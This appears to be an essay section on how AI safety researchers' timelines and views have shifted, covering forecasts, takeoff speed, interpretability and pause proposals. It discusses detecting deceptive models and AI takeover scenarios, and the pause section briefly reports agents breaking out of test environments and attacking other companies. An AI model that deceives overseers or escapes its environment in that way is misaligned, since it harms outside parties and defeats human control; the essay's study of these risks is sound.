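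Less than three months later they revised their forecasts again, by much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November 2026 at less than 4%.

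Assuming no major deliberate slowdown, all six authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

The new forecast depends heavily on one estimate from METR, which would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors tried several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's figure. But that model had given less than a 4% chance to what happened, so its few matching runs may not be a good guide to what comes next. The authors looked for the model's mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

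Other people, including Paul Christiano, revised their timelines after the same METR report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the changes but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought that many were only now taking account of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

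### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus users moved their forecasts later while the AI Futures authors, on balance, moved theirs earlier. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" went from April 2027 to August 2028. To count, a single system must pass a list of tests, including a form of the Turing test and learning to play a 1980s Atari game. AI could become far more useful without anyone showing that one system meets all the conditions, so this date may be a poor guide to progress in general.

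The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a much later date in the spring of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The forecasts were for an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, so an AI that was brilliant at most office work but mediocre at one job would not qualify.

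The 2050 date is also conditional on such an AI arriving before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it existed. Combining the two medians gives a rough chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, that it arrives by 2050, so the overall chance must reach 50% later than that. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it was.

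The table gives the year by which each forecaster or group thought a milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. The milestone differs from row to row.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Earliest forecast listed | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most professions, as well as a typical person | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13: 2040–2050 | none |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts respondents | 2016: 2061 | 2022: 2059; 2023: 2047; December 2024: 2042 |
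| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts respondents | 2022: 2164 | 2023: 2116; December 2024: 2098 |
| Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | Cotra | 2020: about 2050 | 2022: about 2040 |
| 99% of fully remote jobs | Cotra | 2023: 2036 | none |
| 99% of fully remote jobs | Kokotajlo | 2023: 2027 | none |
| 99% of fully remote jobs | Erdil | 2023: 2063 | 2025: 2045, for all remote work |
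| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | December 2025: late 2029 | April 2026: mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Lifland | December 2025: early 2032 | April 2026: mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | August 2026: end of 2028 | November 2026: 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | before November 2026: about 2030 | November 2026: 2027 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | August 2025: April 2027 | July 2026: August 2028 |
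| Better than a 90th-percentile professional in all mainly non-physical occupations | FRI's experts | spring 2026: 2050, if before 2100 | none |

Definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, because a superhuman AI researcher might still be a poor lawyer, but not all of it. The AI Futures authors also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, a milestone at least roughly as demanding as FRI's. FRI's panel answered about six months before the METR report influenced the AI Futures authors, so some of its members may have changed their forecasts since.

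### What a change of forecast can show

A forecaster who never changed their forecast would be ignoring the news, though people often treat a change as an admission of error. Still, good forecasters can't expect their own probability for a fixed event, such as AI being able to do every task by the end of 2040, to rise or fall on average.

Median dates, by contrast, can move later merely because nothing has happened. For example, if a village has a 10% chance of flooding each year, then at the start of 2020 the median date for its next flood is August 2026. If the village still hasn't flooded by the start of 2025, the median moves to August 2031, even though nobody has learned anything new about the river.

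The probability of a flood by the end of 2026 has fallen over the same five years, from 52% to 19%. This doesn't mean that anyone should have expected it to fall. There was a 41% chance of a flood before 2025, which would have raised the probability to 100%. Averaging the two cases gives back the original figure:

0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.19 = 0.52

Drift of this kind could explain much of the change on Metaculus. In August 2025 the median for weakly general AI was 20 months away. If the forecasters had thought it equally likely to arrive in any month, as with the flood, the median would still have been 20 months away in July 2026. The date would have moved from April 2027 to March 2028 without any discouraging news. That would account for 11 of the 16 months. The other five could come from news, doubts about the odd list of tests, or changes in who was forecasting.

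The AI Impacts dates moved against this drift, so the researchers must have been reacting to something, probably faster progress. All three changes were towards earlier dates, which hints that researchers react too slowly. This is weak evidence, because if earlier and later were equally likely each time, three changes in a row would go the same way one time in four. FRI's finding that experts underestimated recent benchmark results also suggests that they react too slowly. Together, these findings give a newcomer a modest reason to expect AI somewhat sooner than the surveys suggest.

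Forecasters can also react too much. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It compares two quantities for a series of probabilities p₀, p₁ and so on up to p_T:

- Movement: (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (p_T − p_(T−1))²
- Uncertainty reduction: p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

The expression p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero when someone is certain. If a person updates correctly, changes of mind should on average make them more certain, and the average drop in uncertainty should equal the average squared change in their probability. A single step from p to a new probability q shows why. Since q must average p, the average of (q − p)² and the average of p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) both equal the average of q² minus p².

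Suppose a forecaster gives a claim 10%, then 50%, then 20%, then 60%.

Movement = 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.41

Uncertainty reduction = 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.09 − 0.24 = −0.15

This forecaster revised their forecast a great deal and ended up less certain than at the start. Someone who did this consistently across many questions would be overreacting to news.

A single series of forecasts proves little, because movement and uncertainty reduction need to match only on average. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% probability and is about to see a test result that has a one-in-five chance of raising it to 50% and will otherwise refute the claim. If the probability rises, movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 0.32. If it drops to zero, movement falls short by 0.08. Weighted by their chances, these differences cancel, but an observer who saw only the first outcome would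 think the person had overreacted.

The longer series, which rises from 10% to 50%, falls to 20% and then climbs to 60%, is more suspicious. Someone who updates perfectly has at most a 20% chance of ever making the first move, then at most a 62.5% chance of making the second and a 33% chance of making the third, so the whole series has at most about a 4% chance. But critics notice forecasters whose estimates swing. Among 100 perfect forecasters, as many as four could have a series like this, and a critic could quote any of them.

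Published AI timelines don't suit the test well. It requires repeated probabilities for the same event, while most forecasters publish median dates and change which milestone they are forecasting. Cotra did give two probabilities for transformative AI by 2036, though her idea of what counted as transformative had shifted between them. Going from 15% to 35% is a movement of 0.04 and raises uncertainty by 0.10. Any single step from a low probability towards 50% would also raise uncertainty. She also said that her 2020 numbers might have been noticeably different on another day, and fluctuations like that add movement without any new information.

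Kokotajlo's dates have gone from 2027 to about 2030 and back again. The first date was for remote jobs and the last was for an AI researcher, so this may not be the sort of swing the test is designed to detect. He may also have been right to move each time, since slower progress in 2025 was a good reason to expect a later date, and METR's report to expect an earlier one.

### What people who deferred would have believed

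Someone who deferred to Cotra in 2020 would have expected transformative AI around 2050. The latest survey of AI researchers at that time gave 2061 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A student starting a doctorate could reasonably have concluded from either forecast that there was time for a whole research career before the crucial period.

By the end of 2022, the student's choice of whom to defer to mattered much more. Cotra, whom forum users named more than any other person that year, had moved her forecast to 2040, while the researchers had moved theirs only to 2059. A student who had read Cotra's 2020 report but missed the update would still have quoted 2050 as her forecast.

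The researchers' latest date, 2042, is close to the date Cotra gave more than two years earlier. This would count in her favour if the milestones were the same and 2042 turned out to be about right, but neither is established. The researchers have so far moved towards her forecast, which is weaker evidence for it than actual events would be.

Timelines have shortened for most of the people in the table, but not for all of them or in every year. The researchers' forecasts for HLMI were stable from 2016 to 2022 and have since moved 17 years earlier. Their date for the automation of all occupations has also moved earlier since 2022, but is still more than 70 years away. Cotra and Erdil both moved their forecasts earlier, though Erdil's first date was much later than Cotra's. Kokotajlo moved his later and then earlier, and Metaculus users moved theirs later between 2025 and 2026.

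Deferring to a whole forecast would have protected the student better than deferring to its median. In 2020, Cotra gave a 15% chance by 2036, which meant the crucial period might begin about a decade after the doctorate ended. A student who remembered only her median of 2050 would have missed this. Adamczewski recommends that summaries of the surveys give two dates, those by which experts consider AI's arrival 20% and 80% likely. For the 2023 survey he suggests 2048 and 2103, which at least makes it hard to plan as though the experts had named a single year.

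## How views on arguments and research priorities have moved

Changes of opinion about arguments and research priorities are harder to trace than revised forecast dates, because nobody seems to have asked the same AI safety researchers the same questions year after year. The evidence comes mainly from essays, interviews and organisations' announcements, which overrepresent people who like to explain their views in public. Even so, it shows that some of the field's best-known researchers have changed their positions on important questions.

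The balance of opinion in a group can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because people join and leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had employed about 30 people to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained that August. If the more worried half left, surveys before and after would show concern falling.

### Sudden takeoff

The early case for AI risk usually included a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or months. Yudkowsky defended the idea in his 2008 debate with Hanson, and Bostrom made it central to *Superintelligence*. A sudden takeoff made the danger easy to explain, since a system that improved that fast could take control before anyone reacted. No survey from those years shows how many researchers agreed, but the field was small and many of its members had learned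 the arguments from Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

Garfinkel wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that by 2022 many people in the field no longer found the case for a sudden takeoff compelling. His impression, which was not based on a count, was that most researchers gave the classic catastrophe scenario less weight than when they first entered the field. If so, the shift came partly from individuals changing their minds, not just from new people arriving.

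A critic replying in the same discussion denied that gradual takeoff was close to a consensus view. The critic thought most people in the field expected AI to take between one week and four years to vastly exceed human intelligence, and knew almost nobody who expected it to take 20 years or more. The critic also denied that the argument for AI risk had ever required takeoff to happen in days instead of years. Garfinkel and the critic could both be largely right about the field, because many people may have moved from expecting weeks to expecting a few years while others kept their earlier views.

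Christiano was the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than 20 years, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in history. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought people would see the acceleration coming.

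The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, from 2023 and early 2024, also suggest that belief in a sudden takeoff never disappeared. Four of the 17 experts considered a "hard takeoff" likely, to varying degrees, and one considered it unlikely. The other 12 either didn't discuss it or took no clear side. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from fairly normal to overrun by superhuman systems in less than a month. Cotra expected takeoff to last between several months and a couple of years.

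In 2026 the idea returned to the centre of the debate under an older name, the intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

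The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do still more of the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. But new ideas become harder to find, so the loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

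Economists describe this balance with a number, r, called the returns to research effort. In a simple version, every doubling of the total research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software r times. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the workforce. Each new doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it. The time it takes is therefore multiplied by:

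2^(1/r) / 2

The table applies this to four values of r, assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the sixth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 14 months |
| 1.0 | 100% | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 3.4 months |
| 1.9 | 72% | 5 weeks |

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. By their calculation, if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the estimates are very uncertain.

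Other constraints could well hinder an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't become infinitely fast unless the time needed to complete the loop rapidly approaches zero. With r at 1.9, the eleventh doubling in the example would take only about a week, which is too short for a three-month training run. Researchers might avoid this problem by improving the same model repeatedly, but it is unclear how far they could improve it that way.

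The paper therefore argues that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation, not that it is the most likely outcome. It also says that the productivity gains from automated research were not yet large enough to start one, though newer systems were probably approaching that level.

Christiano's views have moved too. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. In his September 2026 statement on joining the OpenAI board, Christiano wrote that the first six months after full automation of AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the preceding decade or so. He thought full automation could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. If it came at the early end of that range and the economy then took off, there would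 hardly be time for the four-year doubling of economic output he had predicted would come first.

The 2026 version of the scenario that returned is as fast as Yudkowsky's 2008 version, but it is larger in scale and comes with more warning. Yudkowsky's scenario involved a basement project, while the 2026 version requires enormous data centres and begins inside companies that already publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

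Evidence and argument both seem to have contributed to the first change of view. Machine learning had advanced through steady increases in computing power and data, which made a single decisive insight look less likely, and Christiano and others had offered a detailed alternative. The second change owes more to evidence. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the figures show that research is being automated but don't show an intelligence explosion.

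Timelines also depend on how strong people expect this feedback to be. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point.

### Decision theory and other mathematical foundations

Until the late 2010s, MIRI worked mainly on mathematical questions about ideal agents, including questions in decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose. Its researchers were interested in cases that standard theories handle badly, such as when another agent can predict an AI's choice by running a copy of it. They hoped a better theory would show which kinds of advanced AI are possible and how to build one whose goals stay the same when it modifies itself.

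This was one school among several, even at its height. A commenter on Christiano's statement who had worked in the San Francisco Bay Area since 2016 remembered Yudkowsky and Christiano as the two main intellectual leaders. Yudkowsky thought alignment was so hard that it needed new mathematical foundations, while Christiano thought researchers had a reasonable chance of aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", written by Christiano, Amodei and others, proposed problems that machine learning researchers could work on immediately.

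Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who listed the dangers of deference in 2022, was one of the researchers who chose to work on decision theory. In 2016 he would explain this choice with a chain of reasons linking decision theory to controlling an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he wishes he had said he was doing it "mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and because he knew mathematics and found it interesting. He still thinks the longer explanation was true and useful, but it gave the impression that he had arrived at the priority independently.

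Benson-Tilsen believes many people did the same, and that they put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning persuading everyone not to build such an AI. He calls this a correlated failure caused by deference. Each person may have had sensible reasons to trust Yudkowsky, whom Benson-Tilsen still considers the best strategic thinker on the subject, but they all neglected the same alternative.

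Benson-Tilsen proposes that people keep deferring where they must, but say that they are doing so. If ten researchers say "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does", a listener can examine Yudkowsky's reasons or check whether he holds the view. Benson-Tilsen suspects that undeclared deference also supports the belief that artificial general intelligence will arrive within a decade, which he considers somewhat overconfident and less widely held than it seems.

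Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory for many years, replied that this excused people too easily. He listed several mistakes by Yudkowsky that he said had been obvious at the time. Yudkowsky had set out to build a safe AI before anyone else, without worrying enough that this would inspire competitors. He had thought a small team could win the race even with the extra burden of making its AI safe. He had also expected unrealistically fast progress, including on decision theory, which Dai considers far from solved about 16 years later. Dai had written posts and comments against these views, so he thought anyone planning a career in the field could have studied the questions before deferring.

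Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions could take a career to master, and that he had been very young when he started. He also said he had told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to defer less. Dai wondered whether Yudkowsky's confident style had blinded his readers, or whether taking a salary from an organisation Yudkowsky founded had made disagreement harder. Benson-Tilsen said being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

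Dai's old posts show that someone saw problems without the benefit of hindsight, but not that a newcomer in 2016 could have known to believe him rather than Yudkowsky's other critics, some of whom thought AI risk was nonsense. Dai's distinction between explaining the background to a strategic problem and choosing a strategy is easier to apply. He thought Yudkowsky was good at the first and that people had mistakenly deferred to him on the second.

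MIRI itself eventually changed course. In December 2020 it announced that a separate and mostly unpublished research programme, which it had started in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published a new strategy that put policy first, communication second and research third. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Such an agreement is close to the "social victory" that Benson-Tilsen wishes had not been neglected.

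Researchers moved away from the mathematical work although nobody had refuted it. MIRI's leaders were disappointed with their results and thought time was running out, and better opportunities had appeared elsewhere. Evan Hubinger told the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* that theoretical work had been the best option when no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical, though empirical work had looked much less promising three or four years earlier. On this account, MIRI's early choice was reasonable, and priorities changed because capable models became available.

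Turnover probably mattered as well. Most respondents to AE Studio's 2024 survey had joined the field recently, so they had probably never had to give up the older programme.

Criticism weakened support for the mathematical coherence arguments that Yudkowsky had emphasised in 2016, and by 2022 researchers rarely used them. Garfinkel knew of at least one prominent researcher whom the objections had convinced, but was unsure how many others agreed with them. Some researchers still consider the arguments central to the case for AI risk and think the critics attacked a version that Yudkowsky never defended.

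### Interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction in the FAR AI interviews of 2023 and 2024, with six of the 17 experts in favour and two against. Its supporters hoped to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a neural network. They could then check a model for deception before its release, watch it for dangerous changes while it ran, and find out whether systems develop long-term goals of their own.

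Even supporters of interpretability disagreed about how much to expect from it. *Big Picture AI Safety* quotes Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling it "big if true". Hubinger considered it essential because he saw no other way to rule out deception. He argued that researchers can change how a model is trained and hope this makes deception less likely, but can't tell whether the change helped without looking inside the model.

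Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted more work on tests of a model's outward behaviour, relative to interpretability. Cotra thought such tests could provide up to 85% of what was needed. She thought interpretability had made no comparable progress and lacked a good definition of success, but that people hoped deep down it would provide all of it.

Much of the excitement in 2024 was about sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to an idea people could recognise. That May, Anthropic reported finding millions of features in one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model began to mention the bridge in almost every response.

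The following March, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results. They had tested whether sparse autoencoder features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. A linear probe, a much simpler method that uses a single direction in the model's activity, did better. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

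In May 2025 Nanda argued in "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI" that neither interpretability nor any other known method was likely to give high confidence that a very capable system was honest. He recommended using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. That December, in "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", his team dropped the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main aim. The team would instead start from practical safety problems, measure progress on proxy tasks, and use whichever method worked best.

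Anthropic kept a more ambitious goal. In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (April 2025), Amodei wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This is still less ambitious than Hubinger's hope of ruling out deception altogether, since a test that finds most problems may miss a system that hides its deception well.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of researchers changing their minds because of evidence. Nanda had built his reputation on interpretability and had strong reason to defend it, but his team revised its aims after its own experiments. Those experiments tested one family of methods, so they don't show that interpretability in general will fail. They also took months, whereas no experiment has settled what an intelligence explosion would look like.

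### Pausing AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, but Hinton did not. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt.

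The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* over the following year were just as divided. Three favoured slowing AI development in some way. Ben Cottier was not optimistic that researchers would soon find a good way to align AI, so he wanted time to try several approaches. When the interviewer asked about the field's mistakes, three people named the campaign for a pause, while one supported it.

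Nora Belrose argued against a pause because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models, progress might jump suddenly once the pause ended, and developers might move to places with looser rules. Alex Turner would have liked AI progress to be naturally slower, but considered the campaign for a pause a panicked response to baseless fears. Belrose's argument about weak models is probably weaker now, because researchers can already study models far more capable than those of 2023. Her argument about a sudden jump may be stronger, since computing power accumulated during a pause could run a large automated workforce when it ended.

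In the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities, even if it had to pause alone. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

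Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump rejected new guardrails within days.

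Amodei's two positions can be reconciled. A company that stops alone loses its influence and may not delay anyone else, which is a reason both to drop a unilateral pledge and to ask for a collective one. But the change also suited Anthropic commercially, because it let the company keep developing AI until its rivals agreed to slow down. The announcements don't show which consideration mattered more.

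Other senior figures took similar positions that month. Willison (2026) quotes an essay in which Pachocki called the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd", given the stakes. Pachocki also said the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for AI that can defend against other AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down. Christiano thought that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, but that developers could already do a lot alone, including slowing down when necessary.

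Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, and prepare tools to check whether companies and countries keep to an agreed pace. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

These proposals have more support among the leaders of AI companies than the 2023 letter had. That letter called for developers to stop immediately, while most of the 2026 proposals, like the staff letter that July, would create the means to slow down together and leave open when to use them. Someone who opposed a six-month pause in 2023 could support creating those means without changing their mind about the earlier letter.

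New evidence had nevertheless made the question more urgent. AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked other companies. Turnover can't explain the shift among senior leaders, because Amodei, Altman and Pachocki already held senior positions in 2023 or took them soon afterwards.

### What senior researchers called mistakes

The last question in the FAR AI interviews was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. The table shows how many of the 17 experts raised each of the main complaints reported in *Big Picture AI Safety*.

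| Complaint | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on long theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and public opinion | 3 |

The counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. They also leave out people from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised, as nobody there was available to answer.

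Three people had made Benson-Tilsen's point about neglecting the public at least a year and a half before he published it. Jamie Bernardi blamed the neglect on rationalists' general mistrust of governments. Holly Elmore suspected that researchers wanted a technical solution because they enjoyed technical work. If she is right, people would have neglected public persuasion even without deferring to Yudkowsky, and labelling their deference would not have prevented the mistake.

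Some complaints conflict. Four people thought certain advocates put the public off with extreme or strange views, whereas Krueger thought researchers were too afraid of dramatic language such as "AI might take over". Daniel Filan imagined how it would look if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Yet Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT had made the public and politicians pay attention. Adam Gleave said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

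The four people who saw too little independent thought worried that the field relied on a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Ole Jorgensen thought many people probably deferred without realising it.

### What stayed stable, and what selection can explain

Through all these changes, most AI safety researchers have continued to regard misaligned AI as a serious risk. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, asking how likely AI was to ruin humanity's future. Of the 44 who replied, most gave answers well above 10%, though some were close to zero and others close to certainty. The same year, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. Respondents disagreed widely about which scenario would be the cause if AI did lead to an existential catastrophe.

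The FAR AI interviews found a similar mixture two or three years later. Seven experts at least partly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Turner pointed out that language models usually understand what people mean, unlike the literal-minded genies of earlier arguments. He thought an AI might still take over, but only if a person told it to. Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and was more worried about extreme inequality, which she put at about 5%. The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard views.

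These studies differed in their questions and respondents, so they can't establish a trend. They do suggest that researchers agree more about whether AI is dangerous than about how the danger would arise.

That agreement could persist even if the evidence increasingly counted against it. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 90 of whom consider the risk serious. Ten of the 90 study new evidence and change their minds, leaving 80 worried and 20 unworried. Half of the 20 then leave for work they consider more important. Ten newcomers replace them, all of whom applied because they were worried. The field again has 90 worried researchers and ten unworried ones.

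If this happened every year for five years, 50 people would have changed their minds and an annual survey would still report 90%. An observer would have to ask the people who had left to see the changes. The numbers are invented, and people leave for many reasons, but surveying only those who remain clearly understates how many change their minds. *Big Picture AI Safety* acknowledges this bias, noting that everyone in its sample was at least somewhat persuaded that AI was an existential risk.

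Selection doesn't show that the shared belief is wrong. Researchers may have kept it because the evidence kept supporting it. Hinton and Bengio adopted it after long careers in mainstream machine learning, so selection into AI safety can't explain their views. Surveys also find substantial concern among machine learning researchers, who didn't have to worry about AI to enter their profession. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would be extremely bad, for example by causing extinction. Bensinger's respondents typically gave higher answers, as one would expect if the safety field attracts the most worried people.

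AI safety researchers mostly changed beliefs that they hadn't needed to hold to join the field. A student worried about AI could join expecting either a sudden or a gradual takeoff, and could study decision theory or neural networks. Researchers could therefore change their minds about these questions and stay. Someone who decided that misaligned AI was not a serious risk would have had much less reason to stay, and would soon have been missing from surveys of the field's members.

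## How researchers form and report views of their own

Researchers who agree that misaligned AI is a serious risk still have to choose a project, carry it out, and decide what to say when someone asks for their opinion. They can defer more in some of these than in others. A student can accept a supervisor's choice of project without being sure it is the best one. But the student will have to use their own judgment in hundreds of small decisions that the supervisor never hears about. And when asked for an opinion, the student shouldn't pass off the supervisor's forecasts as their own.

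### Choosing what to work on

Cotton-Barratt recommends that beginners defer in any subject with roughly agreed measures of progress, such as a branch of chemistry or riding a unicycle. They should assume that what they hear is correct but stay curious about why. He would also defer when someone doesn't hope to master a subject and a good answer is well worth the trouble of finding someone to ask. For example, someone moving abroad for a research job can take a lawyer's word about the visa.

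Parts of AI safety meet the first condition. A beginner who trains a neural network can see whether the program runs and how well the network performs. But researchers have no agreed way to measure which research agenda most reduces the risk of an AI takeover. Cotton-Barratt deliberately left such fields out of his advice. He gave the example of choosing which of the world's problems to work on, where he felt more confused about how much to defer but thought it helped to hear existing ideas.

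He also warned that an adviser with better judgment can give worse advice if they can't exchange enough information with the person they are advising. A famous researcher knows more about AI than a student does, but doesn't know that the student hates programming or has a family to support. A student who guesses from an essay what its author would recommend gets no advice about their own case, so an hour with a less eminent adviser may be more useful. Nanda similarly advises people who have no inside view to find someone smart whom they trust, explain their situation and do what that person thinks best.

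In March 2026, a LessWrong user wrote about trying not to form an opinion on AI timelines. They doubted they could improve on Kokotajlo or Cotra, who had spent thousands more hours on the question, and saw no good way to choose between the two. Half joking, they considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

The user later decided that this was a mistake, because choosing whom to follow already takes judgement. Someone who follows superforecasters values past accuracy, while someone who follows the heads of AI companies values inside information. People who defer blindly also can't tell which news should change their minds. The user still approved of deferring, but only after thinking seriously about the subject itself, and expected that learning enough wouldn't take long.

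That may be optimistic. Nanda was still very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research, and he considers the question of whether advanced AI threatens humanity harder than most doctoral topics. But understanding a disagreement is easier than settling it. A student could learn in a few days that Kokotajlo's forecast has depended heavily on how fast METR's time horizon doubles, and would then know which measurements to watch.

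The forum post *Enough about AI timelines* argues that newcomers should pay far less attention to timelines, which can frighten them without helping them decide what to do. It adds that anyone who changes strategy with every new model should probably look for a plan that depends less on when transformative AI arrives. Newcomers can check whether the date matters by comparing their options under an early forecast and a late one. If they would take the same job whether transformative AI was five or 25 years away, they don't need to decide which forecaster to trust. The date may matter a great deal, though, to someone choosing between a job now and a six-year doctorate.

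Researchers can plan for a range of dates. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan accordingly. By his own forecast, a book project had a one-in-five chance of arriving too late, which still left 80% of its expected value. If he had instead relied on a single forecast chosen at random, and it had come out at two years, he might have abandoned the book.

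### Adopting one researcher's agenda

Nanda doubts that accuracy is a strong reason to form an inside view, because he can usually find smarter people who have thought about a question for longer and average their beliefs. He values inside views more for motivation and for the quality of his research. A researcher constantly has to make decisions, such as which odd result to follow up, and needs some idea of what is going on to make them well.

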